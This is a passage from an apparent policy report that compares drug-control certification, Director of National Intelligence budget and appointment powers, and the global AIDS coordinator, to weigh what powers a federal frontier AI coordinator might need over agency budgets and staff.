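The Pentagon might have added some of the money anyway. When it submitted its draft in September, it said it might add drug funding after finishing its overall budget with OMB. The draft was also $39 million below what the Pentagon received for fiscal 1998, so more than half of the $74 million increase only made up for that cut.

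GAO's figures for the four agencies, in millions of dollars, show how little a certificate was worth at OMB.

| Agency | Fiscal 1998 | Autumn request | Certified | President's request | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEA | 1,200 | 1,309 | 1,309 | 1,255 | 1,299 |
| Customs | 606 | 773 | 773 | 673 | 956 |
| SAMHSA | 1,320 | 1,438 | 1,630 | 1,360 | 1,481 |
| Defense | 848 | 809 | Refused | 883 | 937 |

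The president's budget gave the three certified agencies $424 million less than ONDCP had certified, a cut of 11 percent. Only the Pentagon, which had failed certification, got more at that stage than it had requested in the autumn.

The SAMHSA case shows the limits of this power most clearly. ONDCP wanted the agency to treat many more addicts. In October 1997 it drafted a letter refusing certification and demanding at least $400 million more for treatment and $50 million for prevention among young people. After two meetings, the health department amended the request it had already sent to OMB, adding about $192 million for drug programs. SAMHSA officials told GAO that this was an unusual and significant concession. ONDCP certified the new request about a week later. OMB kept the money for expanding treatment but cut elsewhere, leaving SAMHSA's total $270 million below the certified amount.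 The threat of refusal changed what the department asked for, but OMB and the president still set the total.

ONDCP did better when it appealed to OMB. It sought $719 million across several agencies, and the president approved an extra $100 million to be divided on ONDCP's advice. Customs got $25 million of that for equipment to inspect cargo at the border, but the president's budget still left it $100 million short of its certified request.

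Congress added $816 million to the president's drug request, mostly through an emergency spending law in October 1998. That month it also passed a law stating that drug control should be near the top of the Pentagon's priorities after fighting wars. McCaffrey had argued much the same, but he opposed the law as an attempt by Congress to micromanage drug strategy. The emergency money didn't follow the certification decisions. Customs, which had passed, got $267 million, and the Pentagon got $42 million.

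McCaffrey's refusal probably forced OMB to choose a figure for a program it might otherwise have ignored, and gave Congress a reason to look at it. But this effect depended on an OMB and a president willing to spend more.

### Earlier refusals, and too few staff

GAO's *Reauthorization of the Office of National Drug Control Policy* (1993) records two budget refusals that came before McCaffrey's refusal of the Pentagon's. In 1991 ONDCP refused the Internal Revenue Service's drug budget, and the Treasury responded by adding almost $15 million and the equivalent of 100 full-time staff. In 1992 ONDCP refused the budget of SAMHSA's predecessor, partly because funding for a block grant was not keeping up with inflation. The Los Angeles Times was therefore wrong to call McCaffrey's move unprecedented, and ONDCP officials were wrong when they later told GAO that the Pentagon's was the only budget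 the office had ever refused.

Threats were more common than refusals. ONDCP would send a department a refusal letter marked "draft", and the department would raise its request. Two departments did so in 1990. Five did so in 1991, adding a total of $105.3 million. That was less than one percent of the $12.2 billion federal drug budget for fiscal 1993, and OMB could still cut the requests. But a draft letter takes a coordinator very little effort, and it lets a department give way without a public defeat.

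The 1988 law originally required ONDCP to certify the budgets of every program manager, agency and department. ONDCP told GAO that it did not have the staff to read hundreds of program budgets. It requested no program budgets for its fiscal 1992 and 1993 reviews, and for fiscal 1994 it requested the budgets of four programs in two agencies. The administration was then proposing to cut the office from 112 people to 25. GAO recommended that Congress let ONDCP choose which budgets to certify and when, but Congress did not act.

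A frontier AI coordinator would have far fewer programs to review than the drug control office does, but would need to read more than department budgets, where CAISI would be easy to miss. The coordinator would need someone who knew NIST's laboratory accounts, and probably someone with similar knowledge of each of the larger agencies.

The Pentagon also gave ONDCP little time to review its drug budgets. It sent the fiscal 1993 budget in December 1991, after the defense secretary had approved it, which left almost no time to change anything. ONDCP asked for the next one by August and got it in October. In 1997, McCaffrey had to judge a draft because the final version would have come too late. A coordinator who wants to influence the Pentagon's AI spending should expect similar delays.

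Certification can also stop when administrations change. In the fall of 1992, with a new president about to take office, ONDCP generally did not certify department budgets because it was waiting for new guidance. The fiscal 2029 AI budget will avoid this problem because agencies will finish their requests more than a year before the next inauguration, but the fiscal 2030 budget will not.

GAO also interviewed officials at the education, justice and health departments, and heard complaints about ONDCP in 24 of 28 interviews. The office had given agencies about 400 objectives, each of which needed its own implementation plan, and many officials saw this as micromanagement. The worst disputes were about data. ONDCP wanted the national household survey on drug use to grow from about 8,800 people to 20,000. The institute that ran the survey objected that this would cost perhaps $3 million for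 a modest gain in precision. According to the institute's parent agency, ONDCP threatened to block other surveys until it gave in. GAO concluded that the law gave ONDCP no such power.

ONDCP had a stake in the survey's results because they helped determine whether its strategy looked successful. In 1990 the office announced that frequent cocaine use had fallen sharply, although the change was not statistically significant. An AI coordinator who could decide how agencies measured dangerous capabilities and had to report progress to the president would face the same temptation to make the results look good.

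### The smaller powers over money

ONDCP has three other powers over drug money, which apply after Congress has appropriated it.

The power ONDCP has used is approval of agency requests to move money. An agency needs the director's approval before asking Congress to reprogram or transfer more than $5 million, or 10 percent of a drug program or account. If the director doesn't answer within 30 days, the request counts as approved. An agency can appeal a rejection to the president. Congress lowered the threshold to $1 million in 2006 and set the present one in 2018. In fiscal 1999 ONDCP handled two requests, for $19.5 million from the State Department and $45 million from the Pentagon, although the Pentagon said its request didn't need approval. ONDCP officials told GAO that they could not recall ever rejecting a request.

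The director may also move money between drug agencies if the heads of all affected agencies agree, the sum does not exceed 3 percent of the losing agency's drug funds, and Congress is told in advance. As of May 1999 ONDCP had never made such a transfer, and its officials did not expect to. They thought even proposing one could damage their relations with agencies. Congress had just raised the cap from 2 percent, but GAO judged that the need for consent left the director no stronger than before. For frontier AI the cap alone would make the power trivial, since 3 percent of CAISI's budget is about $300,000.

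The director's strongest power on paper is the fund control notice. It lets the director tell an agency when to spend drug money and on which projects, unless that contradicts a specific appropriation or statute. It resembles OMB's apportionment footnotes but carries weaker penalties. If an employee disregards a notice, the director can request discipline, but the agency's own head decides whether to impose it.

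ONDCP had not issued any notices by May 1999, but its later circular on budget execution repeats that the director may limit an agency's spending this way. GAO thought the power made ONDCP's requests more persuasive even if ONDCP never used it. That is plausible but hard to check, and agencies have reason to discount a threat that nobody has carried out.

A separate section of the U.S. Code requires agencies to notify the director in writing before they change their drug policies, except in emergencies.

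### What agencies thought in 2011

Twelve years after the 1999 review, for *Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2011), GAO sent a questionnaire to six of the 49 agencies and programs in the drug budget, then interviewed officials about their answers. It chose agencies with large drug budgets, including the Pentagon, the DEA and SAMHSA, and warned that the results could not be generalized to the others.

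Five of the six found the process very or somewhat effective at identifying priorities, and five said the same about securing enough resources. Four said it gave a good record of spending. But officials at five agencies also said that ONDCP's guidance alone did not decide their priorities, usually because their department or OMB made the choice.

Timing was the most common complaint. The July 1 deadline for ONDCP's guidance falls after agencies have started on their budgets. In three of the previous five years, two of the agencies had to give their first drafts to their departments before the guidance arrived. Officials at three agencies wanted it in February or March. ONDCP said it couldn't write the guidance before publishing its annual strategy, which in 2010 came out in May, three months late. It promised to be earlier in future.

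A frontier AI coordinator could easily repeat this mistake. The task force's February report would leave time for spring guidance on the fiscal 2029 budget, but only if it comes out on time and lists programs and dollar amounts.

Officials at three agencies also complained that ONDCP asked for increases without naming anything to cut. In June 2010 ONDCP, OMB and the White House Domestic Policy Council issued a joint memorandum that made the agencies responsible for finding the cuts. So even an office with certification power used a joint memorandum with OMB, a tool that requires no special law.

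ONDCP officials told GAO that they valued the right to refuse a budget because it gave them leverage in negotiations. They believed the office had used this right once in 22 years.

### What counts as drug control

The scope of a certifier's authority depends on which spending counts. Many agencies do drug work as part of something else, and they must by law estimate the drug-related share of their spending with a documented calculation. ONDCP has changed the list of agencies included more than once.

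In fiscal 1999 the drug budget was $17.9 billion. Its largest agency item was the Bureau of Prisons, at $2.1 billion, because federal prisons held many people convicted of drug crimes. The federal courts accounted for another $647 million. By fiscal 2010 ONDCP had moved both to an appendix for agencies whose main mission was not drug control and whose drug spending was not clearly itemized in the president's budget. The main budget then listed 23 agencies and programs, and the appendix listed another 26. The two lists together covered about $22 billion.

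In 2006 Congress called for a drug budget that showed the full range of federal spending, including the costs of the consequences of drug use. In 2008 the National Academy of Public Administration recommended a comprehensive budget so that policymakers could see the whole. In response, ONDCP abolished the appendix in February 2011 and added 18 agencies or programs to the main budget. To qualify, a program needed a connection to drug control and an acceptable way to estimate its drug share from data. ONDCP left out programs that met only the first condition and said it would review them over the next year.

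The new budget, for fiscal 2012, covered 39 agencies and programs and requested about $26 billion. That was $4 billion more than in 2010, but the difference compares money allocated for 2010 with a request for 2012, so it doesn't measure the effect of the redefinition. The change in ONDCP's authority is clearer, because the 18 additions now had to go through budget review and certification. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Office of National Drug Control Policy* (2013) still listed the scope of the budget among the questions that Congress might debate.

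The Pentagon's figure was also incomplete because, as GAO noted in 1999, it omitted significant operating and overhead costs. McCaffrey and Cohen had fought over $141 million in a budget that understated the cost of the Pentagon's drug work. The fiscal 2012 list has a separate entry for the cost of flying aircraft and sailing ships on counterdrug missions.

For frontier AI, the choice between a strict count and a broad one would also decide whether a coordinator could certify CISA's whole budget and object to cuts in it. CISA's leaders might welcome the coordinator's support, though the homeland security secretary might not want another reviewer. The documented calculation is worth copying in either case, because auditors can check it when an agency claims that its ordinary work is about AI.

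### Whether the strategies changed what the government bought

Federal drug spending rose from about $4.7 billion in 1988, the year Congress created ONDCP, to about $12.2 billion in 1993. Certification can't be credited with this increase, because the largest documented effect of ONDCP's threats in that period was the $105.3 million in 1991, and drugs were a leading political issue throughout.

How the money was divided is a better test. Under the first four strategies, in fiscal 1990 to 1993, treatment and prevention received $15.2 billion of $44.7 billion, or 34 percent. The rest went to law enforcement, interdiction and programs abroad. In fiscal 1999, after six more years of strategies, reviews and letters, treatment and prevention received 33 percent.

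A steady share doesn't prove that ONDCP had no influence, since its early strategies deliberately favored enforcement. But by 1997, expanding treatment was one of its main priorities, and it had pressed the health department hard for it. ONDCP had also begun to measure results and published 94 targets for the strategy in 1998, but it did not use the targets to build the drug budget.

### An office whose law keeps expiring

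The law authorizing ONDCP expired in 1994, 1997, 2003 and 2010. Congress renewed it each time, but the last renewal came eight years late, in 2018. During that lapse, annual spending laws kept the office open, and it continued to review budgets. Agencies apparently still took part, which suggests that they were responding to ONDCP's place in the White House as much as to the statute.

The 2018 law restored the director's powers and required the office to have a coordinator who analyzes agencies' performance and budgets. It also repealed the clause that had set the last end date, so the director's budget powers no longer lapse by default. The office still has to ask Congress for its own money every year. A version of the U.S. Code section that includes laws passed by the current Congress shows no amendment since November 2019, so the procedure described above still applied in 2026.

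## Setting a budget and moving money: intelligence and global AIDS

Unlike the drug policy director, who judges budgets that other officials have written, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) decides what goes into a budget. Congress created the DNI post in December 2004 in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. The act put the DNI in charge of the budget for the National Intelligence Program, which pays for all of the CIA and for the strategic work of the other intelligence agencies. It also lets the DNI move some of that money later, even if the agency losing it objects.

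### What the 9/11 Commission asked for

Before the reform, the Director of Central Intelligence ran the CIA and nominally headed the other intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission reported in July 2004 that the director's only budget power outside the CIA was to combine the requests of 15 agencies into a single program. The program still reached the president and Congress in 15 separate volumes.

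The money bypassed the director too. Congress put most intelligence funding in the Defense Department's appropriations to keep it secret. The secretary of defense passed the CIA its share and directly funded the NSA and the satellite and imagery agencies. The FBI's share went to the attorney general. The director couldn't move money or staff between agencies over a cabinet officer's objection, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004).

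The commission wanted Congress to appropriate the money to a new intelligence director, who would divide it among the agencies and shift it when a new priority emerged, as counterterrorism had in the 1990s. It also wanted a separate appropriations act for intelligence. The commissioners pictured the director as something like the head of a large company, who controls the money and can dismiss division chiefs but leaves the work to the divisions. They admitted that a director with no agency to run might have a weaker base of support, but they thought the person dividing the money shouldn't also be competing for it.

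Congress accepted part of this.

| | Before 2004 | The commission's proposal | The 2004 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the budget | Director combines agencies' requests | Director submits one unified budget | Director "determines" the budget, and the president approves it |
| Receiving the money | Mostly the Defense Department | The director | Still mostly the Defense Department |
| Releasing the money | Director controls only the CIA's spending | Director apportions it | OMB apportions it as the director instructs |
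| Moving money between agencies | Only if nobody affected objects | Director decides | Director decides, within limits and with OMB's approval |
| Place in government | Head of the CIA | Executive Office of the President | Outside the Executive Office, and barred from running any intelligence agency |

The Bush administration's first draft would have given the director full budget authority over the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, according to Dustin Carmack, a former chief of staff in the director's office. In *Intelligence Community*, a chapter of the Project 2025 plan for a conservative president, he blames hurried negotiations in Congress for the vaguer powers that became law.

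### Determining a budget

The procedure is in section 102A of the *National Security Act of 1947*, as amended (50 U.S.C. § 3024).

1. The director sends the agencies, and the departments they belong to, budget guidance based on the president's intelligence priorities.
2. The agencies and departments send back proposals, along with any other information the director asks for.
3. The director takes advice, where appropriate, from a council that includes the attorney general and the secretaries of state, defense, energy, homeland security and the Treasury.
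4. The director must then "develop and determine" a single budget for the whole program.
5. The budget goes to the president for approval, with any comments from the department heads.

The Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011) notes that the old director could only "facilitate" the budget's development. The power to determine a budget, rather than facilitate it, changes who has to appeal. When the drug policy director refused to certify the Pentagon's request in 1997, the Pentagon's figure stood until OMB changed it. If he had been able to determine that budget, his figure would have stood, and the defense secretary would have had to persuade the president to change it.

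Determining a budget also lets the DNI cut one program to pay for another, while a certifier can report only that a request is too small. The DNI can notice when two agencies request money for the same job. If two intelligence agencies planned to build the same tests of what frontier models can do, Clayton could pay for only one set.

The power covers the request only. Congress still decides what to appropriate, and the president can change the budget before it gets there.

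### National and military intelligence

The director's budget authority does not extend to the Military Intelligence Program. The secretary of defense develops that program's budget, and the director only participates. The law excludes from the national program any work by the military departments to gather intelligence solely for tactical operations.

In practice, the line between the national and military intelligence programs depends on whom the work serves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Satellite images that several departments use belong to the national program, while a capability that meets a need unique to the Pentagon belongs to the military one. The NSA and some projects get money from both. Military money can also pay to expand a national system.

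The two sides coordinate through the Consolidated Intelligence Guidance, which the director issues jointly with the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence. Program managers on both sides use it to finish their submissions. Each side runs its own budget cycle, and at least four fiscal years' budgets are in progress at any time.

For each fiscal year, the government publishes the totals requested and appropriated for each program and keeps nearly everything else secret. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and the last column is the national program's share of the combined total.

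| | National program | Military program | National share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024, appropriated | 76.5 | 29.8 | 72% |
| Fiscal 2026, requested | 81.9 | 33.6 | 71% |
| Fiscal 2027, requested | 81.9 | 50.0 | 62% |

ODNI's press release *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026) gives the national request for fiscal 2027, and the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request* gives the military one. The national request is unchanged from the previous year, while the military request has grown by almost half, for reasons that are secret. If Congress agreed to both, the director would control a noticeably smaller share of US intelligence spending than two years earlier.

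Congress may well not agree. It provided $30.9 billion of the $33.6 billion the Pentagon requested for military intelligence in fiscal 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026). But for the National Intelligence Program in fiscal 2025, it appropriated $73.3 billion, according to ODNI's *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), which was almost exactly what the president requested.

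These sums are far larger than the budgets for civilian work on frontier AI. At $81.9 billion a year, the national program spends CAISI's entire fiscal 2026 budget in a little over an hour. But the law restricts where the money can go, so the director can't simply transfer that amount to CAISI.

### Directing the release of money

OMB must apportion National Intelligence Program money at the "exclusive direction" of the DNI. Elsewhere in the government, OMB decides how to apportion an agency's money, and a coordinator has to ask for its help. The DNI also tells departments how to distribute the money among their intelligence agencies and can withhold funds from an agency that ignores the DNI's spending priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Director of Central Intelligence, who led the intelligence community before the DNI position existed, had no such power.

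This authority has two weak points. The Impoundment Control Act applies to the money, so withholding it can delay a program but can't cancel it. The money also still goes through the departments, so a Pentagon comptroller has to carry out the director's instructions. If a comptroller doesn't, the director must report it to the president and Congress within 15 days. The drug policy director has much the same sanction, except that here a defiant comptroller is disobeying an order about money Congress has already appropriated.

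An agency also needs the director's approval to transfer or reprogram national intelligence money, unless it follows procedures the director has set. The secretary of defense only has to consult the director before moving military intelligence money.

### How much the director can move

The director can also start a transfer. OMB must approve it, and the director must consult the heads of the affected departments, though consulting them doesn't require their agreement. The money must go to a higher-priority intelligence activity, and the transfer must meet an emerging need or improve effectiveness or efficiency. The director must then send the committees of Congress a report explaining how the transfer meets these conditions.

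Further limits apply unless the department head consents, or the CIA's director in the CIA's case. In any fiscal year, the total the director of national intelligence takes from a department or agency must be less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of its money in the national program. The transfer also can't end an acquisition program, such as the purchase of a new satellite. The department head or CIA director can delegate consent only to their deputy, so a budget official can't approve a transfer that exceeds these limits.

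Both ceilings apply, so the lower one sets the limit. If an agency has $500 million in the national program, the director could take just under $25 million, or 5 percent, in a year without consent. Five percent of a $4 billion agency's money is $200 million, but the dollar ceiling limits the director to just under $150 million, or 3.75 percent. The two ceilings are equal at $3 billion. Above that size, the share the director can take shrinks as the agency's budget grows, falling to just under 1.5 percent at $10 billion.

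The intelligence community has 18 members. If the director took the maximum of $150 million from each, the total would be $2.7 billion, or about 3 percent of the fiscal 2027 request. The real maximum is lower, because several members are too small to lose that much. It may be much lower if the NSA and the Pentagon's other agencies have to share one department's limit. The law applies the ceilings to "any department or agency, as appropriate", which leaves that question open.

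Congress has not raised the dollar ceiling since 2004, although prices have risen by well over half. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and authorities of the Director of National Intelligence* lists every amendment to the section through 2025, and none changed either ceiling. A 2010 law created a separate way to end major systems whose costs have grown critically.

The intelligence ceilings are generous for frontier AI. A single transfer of $149 million would exceed the $84 million that IFP estimates CAISI would need to do all its assigned tasks. Transferred money also stays available for as long as other money in the receiving account, so the director could move money that was about to expire into an account with another year to run.

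The director can move money out of the national program only to develop and field systems of common concern for handling intelligence, or to close critical gaps in sharing intelligence or getting access to it. A secure channel that carried the NSA's findings about a model to CISA would probably qualify, but CAISI's tests of whether models can help someone make biological weapons probably would not.

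The statute may offer a way around this. The president, or the DNI and a department's head acting together, can designate any part of that department as an element of the intelligence community. Clayton and the Commerce Secretary could apparently designate CAISI with two signatures, which would bring its work into the national program and make it eligible for transfers. But the drawbacks would be serious. Companies give CAISI their unreleased models voluntarily, and some would surely hesitate to give them to an intelligence agency. It would also be odd to make part of a measurement laboratory an intelligence agency.

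Copying the intelligence ceilings into a frontier AI law would do little. Five percent of CAISI's $10 million is $500,000, enough for one technical employee at IFP's assumed cost of $350,000. If the percentage applied to NIST's whole laboratory budget of $843.9 million, the ceiling would be about $42 million, so the choice of budget would matter far more than the percentage.

### Section 1018

The Pentagon's intelligence agencies were the main obstacle to the 2004 reform. Lawmakers disagreed about how much control a new director should have over the budgets of agencies that also support troops in combat. They settled the dispute with section 1018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence*. The section requires the president to issue guidelines so that the director's powers are used in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the statutory responsibilities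 of department heads. The full text, printed as a note in the U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence*, names the OMB director among the officials protected and cites the laws that set out the authority of the secretaries of state, defense, energy, homeland security and the Treasury, and of the attorney general.

How much this limits the director depends on how one reads "abrogate". On a narrow reading, the director can cut the NSA's budget over the defense secretary's protest, because the secretary still runs the department and can appeal to the president. On a broad reading, running a department includes deciding what its agencies need, so the cut would intrude on the secretary's authority. The narrow reading seems better, since the broad one would leave the director little of the power to "determine" that Congress granted in the same law. But a secretary who prefers the broad reading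 can use it to delay almost any decision.

President George W. Bush tried to clear this up on July 30, 2008, by revising Executive Order 12333, the basic presidential order on intelligence. The revised order requires agencies to carry out the director's directives. A department head who thinks a directive violates section 1018 can take the dispute to the director, the National Security Council or the president, so the burden of objecting falls on the department head. The Congressional Research Service described the revision as an attempt to supply missing guidance on the director's powers, but reported in December 2011 that no president had issued the guidelines that section 1018 requires.

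### The money stays at the Pentagon

James Clapper, who became director in August 2010, was probably better placed than anyone to reduce the Pentagon's control over intelligence money, because he had just served as its under secretary for intelligence. He planned to submit the national program's budget separately from the Defense Department's. Members of the House objected, and as of late 2011 he had not carried out the plan, the Congressional Research Service reported.

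The objection isn't surprising. When the 9/11 Commission wrote its report, the defense subcommittees of the appropriations committees made the final decisions on most intelligence money, and a separate budget would have threatened that role. Before the reform, the secretary of defense controlled an estimated 85 percent of intelligence spending.

This arrangement weakens the director of national intelligence because Pentagon budget staff handle the accounts and know them better than the director's staff do, and because an NSA director who wants more money has two bosses to ask. A coordinator for frontier AI could face the same difficulty with every department, since CAISI's budget is part of NIST's, which is part of the Commerce Department's.

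### Whether the director's powers have worked

Philip Zelikow, who ran the commission's staff, told Congress in 2004 that a new intelligence office without its own institutional base would need powers at least as strong as the commission proposed. Otherwise, he warned, it would be a "bureaucratic fifth wheel" that made matters worse. Carmack thinks the warning came true. Robert Gates, Bush's first choice for director, had similar doubts and declined the job. Gates said the law gave the director no troops and no real new powers over money or hiring, and he thought the job could succeed only if the president said publicly that the director was in charge.

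Michael McConnell, the second director, also complained in 2007 that he couldn't manage the community properly because every agency except the CIA belonged to another department. But he admitted that the 2004 law had strengthened the post and that the community's leaders had not yet written guidance spelling out the new powers. The House Intelligence Committee said it was disappointed that he had not taken a more directive role. In late 2008 the office's inspector general, Edward Maguire, reported that most of the officials his staff interviewed, including senior ones, could not clearly explain what the office was for.

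John Ratcliffe, the director in 2020, said his predecessors had led the intelligence agencies only on paper. He credited his success in changing that entirely to President Trump, who kept telling agencies to go through him. According to Carmack, agencies get around a director they don't respect by taking their case to OMB or the appropriations committees, or by waiting for the director to leave. He also argues that the director can't in practice redirect appropriated money to higher priorities. He says the president should tell the director what to address, for example catastrophic threats such as bioweapons. Carmack was part of Ratcliffe's team and was writing a program for a future president, so he had reason to portray the post as weak without White House support. But his account agrees with those of McConnell and Gates, who served different presidents.

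Defenders can point to the joint guidance with the Pentagon and projects that both programs fund. Carmack himself thinks coordination among intelligence agencies has improved significantly since 2001. Some observers also see the missing section 1018 guidelines as a good sign, because no department has felt threatened enough to demand them. But departments would also have stayed quiet if directors had never used their powers against them.

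Public evidence can't show whether the director of national intelligence has moved billions of dollars between agencies or almost nothing. GAO could trace what became of the budgets the drug office certified, but nobody outside government can do the same for intelligence, because only the totals are public.

Short tenures were one of the clearer causes of the director's weakness. John Negroponte, the first director, stayed for 22 months, McConnell for about 23 and Dennis Blair for 16. None of the three could follow a full thirty-month budget cycle, and an agency that disliked a director's decision had good reason to wait for the next director.

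The office is now shrinking. In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) proposed that the director plan staff cuts and move the office's biosecurity center to the CIA. The next month Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, announced that she would cut the office by more than 40 percent. A law of December 2025 ended the director's power to set up new intelligence centers and repealed the section on transferring staff between agencies, but it did not change the director's powers over money.

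In May 2026 the Senate Intelligence Committee revived another of its proposals from the year before. The bill it reported, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would abolish the council of secretaries that advises on the budget. Department heads would lose one opportunity to object, although they could still attach comments to the budget. The bill would also authorize $568 million for the account that pays for the director's management work, plus a classified amount.

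Clayton therefore keeps the power to determine a budget of about $82 billion but has fewer people to study it. A similar staff shortage kept the drug office from reviewing most program budgets.

### Giving the coordinator the money: global AIDS

Congress rejected the commission's central idea for intelligence, which was to appropriate money to the coordinator, but it had already adopted a version of that idea for AIDS. In January 2003 President Bush proposed spending $15 billion over five years on HIV in poor countries, mostly in Africa. Several agencies already worked on the disease abroad, chiefly the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). That May Congress created a Global AIDS Coordinator in the State Department, who is confirmed by the Senate and reports directly to the secretary of state.

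The 2003 law lets the coordinator transfer money to other agencies and resolve their disputes over funding. It also requires the coordinator to directly approve all US activities against HIV, including their funding, in a list of hard-hit countries. Most importantly, Congress put most of the program's money in a State Department account under the coordinator's control, so an agency that wanted to treat patients with that money had to get it from the coordinator.

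Each year the American agencies working in a country wrote a single plan showing what each would do and what it would cost. The coordinator's office in Washington reviewed the plan, changed it if necessary and then sent each agency its share. This avoids the main weakness of certification. The coordinator doesn't have to persuade an agency to ask for money, or OMB to accept the request, because the agency has nothing to spend until the coordinator approves. The arrangement also satisfies the rule that agencies may spend an appropriation only on its stated purposes, because Congress appropriated the money for HIV work from the start and the coordinator could pass it to whichever agency was best at a particular job.

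The program grew into one of the largest efforts any country has made against a single disease and has spent more than $100 billion. In 2003 about 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking HIV drugs. By 2024 the program was supporting treatment for more than 20 million people worldwide. The State Department credits it with saving about 25 million lives, an estimate that depends on a model of what would have happened without the program.

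In an early outside test, Eran Bendavid and Jayanta Bhattacharya of Stanford University compared 12 African countries on which the program concentrated with 29 others. They reported in 2009 that AIDS deaths had fallen by about 10 percent in the 12 countries relative to the others, which meant more than a million deaths averted by 2007. But they found no difference in the share of adults with HIV.

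The money and the drugs explain most of this success, and they would have saved many lives however the program was organized. The coordinator's control plausibly added speed and a single plan in places where two agencies would otherwise have run separate programs. No comparison isolates that effect, because no similar country program gave the same sums to the agencies separately.

The arrangement also caused friction. CDC tended to work through health ministries and USAID through contractors and charities, and the two agencies competed for shares of each country's budget. The annual plans took months of staff time. As the office in Washington began to track results clinic by clinic and shift money accordingly, some staff abroad complained that it was dictating targets to people who knew the country better.

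Congress also limited how the coordinator could divide the money. The 2003 law recommended or required that fixed shares go to particular kinds of work, including 55 percent to treatment and a third of prevention money to programs promoting abstinence until marriage. Country teams had to fit their plans to these shares even where a different mix would have suited the local epidemic better. Congress loosened the rules in 2008.

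Controlling money also does not protect a coordinator from the president. In January 2025, President Trump paused foreign aid, and stop-work orders reached HIV clinics within days. The State Department then issued a waiver for lifesaving treatment. The administration went on to dismantle USAID, which had carried out much of the program. A proposed $400 million cut to the program failed that summer because Congress dropped it from a package of canceled funds.

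For frontier AI, a similar appropriation could be small. Congress could give a coordinator $100 million, the sum that Representative Obernolte proposed for CAISI, to buy tests of AI models for nuclear risks from the Energy Department's laboratories, tests for biological risks from Health and Human Services, and other tests from CAISI. That would be more useful than the power to certify a dozen budgets that each devote only a tiny share to frontier AI. But agencies might then cut their own spending on the subject and leave the coordinator to pay. They would also struggle to hire permanent specialists with money that might go to another agency a year later.

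### The drug office's grants

The drug control office, which can only certify most agencies' budgets, has a small amount of money of its own. Congress gives it roughly $300 million a year for High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas, regions where federal agents and local police investigate together, and about $109 million for local groups that try to keep young people off drugs. These grants total about one percent of federal drug spending and many times what the office spends on its own staff.

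The office pays federal, state and local agencies from the trafficking money. A board in each area, half federal and half state, local and tribal, decides on the local plan. The director therefore has modest influence once an area exists, but a federal agency has to work with the local police to get part of the money. The office pays CDC to administer the grants to young people's groups, so it can run a national program without a large staff.

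In its fiscal 2006 budget, the Bush administration proposed moving the trafficking program to the Justice Department and cutting it by more than half. The first Trump administration wanted to move it to the DEA. Congress refused both times. Police departments across the country receive the money, and they contact their representatives in Congress when it is at risk. A coordinator whose only power is to review other agencies' budgets has no such supporters. Frontier AI grants would probably have fewer supporters than the trafficking program, since most of the money would go to a handful of laboratories.

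## Power over appointments and staff

Most of the money CAISI needs would pay for people, and a coordinator can influence agencies through people as well as budgets. A coordinator could have a say in who runs an agency and in that person's evaluation or dismissal. They might also be able to move staff between agencies or hire their own experts. The director of national intelligence is the best test case, because Congress has at some point given the post a version of most of these powers.

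### Choosing who runs an agency

*Title 50* of the U.S. Code sorts senior intelligence posts into three groups, which determine the director's role in filling a vacancy.

| The director's role | Posts |
|---|---|
| Recommends a candidate to the president | CIA director; the director's own principal deputy |
| Must agree to the candidate | Heads of the NSA, the National Reconnaissance Office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; intelligence chiefs at State, Energy, Treasury, Homeland Security and the FBI |
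| Must be consulted | Head of the Defense Intelligence Agency; the Coast Guard's intelligence chief; the assistant attorney general for national security |

If the director of national intelligence refuses to agree, the department head may not fill the job or send the president a name. Both can then take their case to the president, whom the director cannot block. The power was weaker before 2004, when a defense secretary could send the president a name despite the intelligence chief's objection, as long as the secretary noted it.

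NSA director is the key post for frontier AI because the director decides which models need review. If the job falls vacant, the defense secretary will need Jay Clayton to agree to a candidate, and Clayton can first ask how the candidate would set the threshold for review. But the job usually opens only every three or four years, and nothing binds the new director to the answer.

The other posts on the list have less to do with frontier AI. At the Energy Department, Clayton has a say in who becomes intelligence chief but not in who runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. He has no formal say in who leads CAISI, CISA or the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

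### Evaluation and removal

The appointments law doesn't cover dismissal, but President Bush's 2008 revision of Executive Order 12333 gave the director of national intelligence some say in it. The director may recommend that the president remove the CIA's director, and must confer with department heads about removing most of the other officials whose appointments need the director's agreement. If the director and a department head disagree, either can take the matter to the president.

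Taking part in performance reviews gives a coordinator more regular contact with agency leaders than the power to remove them does. Career executives run most programs, and their annual ratings affect their bonuses. Presidential appointees such as CISA's director don't receive these ratings. Department heads could invite an AI coordinator to comment on the ratings of the few executives whose work is mainly frontier AI. This would require the departments' agreement but no new law.

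### Blair and Panetta

The authority of Dennis Blair, the third director of national intelligence, over personnel counted for little without the president's support. President Obama announced Blair and Leon Panetta, his choice to run the CIA, on the same day in January 2009, so the director's duty to recommend a CIA chief had no practical effect.

In May Blair issued a directive that let him choose his own representative in each foreign country. The representative would normally be the CIA's station chief, its senior officer there, but in a few places could be another agency's officer. In a country where the United States mainly cooperates on intercepting communications, for example, an NSA officer might be the better choice. The next day Panetta told CIA employees to disregard the directive. The CIA argued that foreign intelligence services already dealt with its station chiefs and that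 a second American representative would confuse them.

Blair had the better legal case, because the law puts the CIA's director in charge of relations with foreign intelligence services "under the direction of" the director of national intelligence. The Senate Intelligence Committee sided with Blair that summer. In November, the White House decided that station chiefs would remain the representatives of the director of national intelligence.

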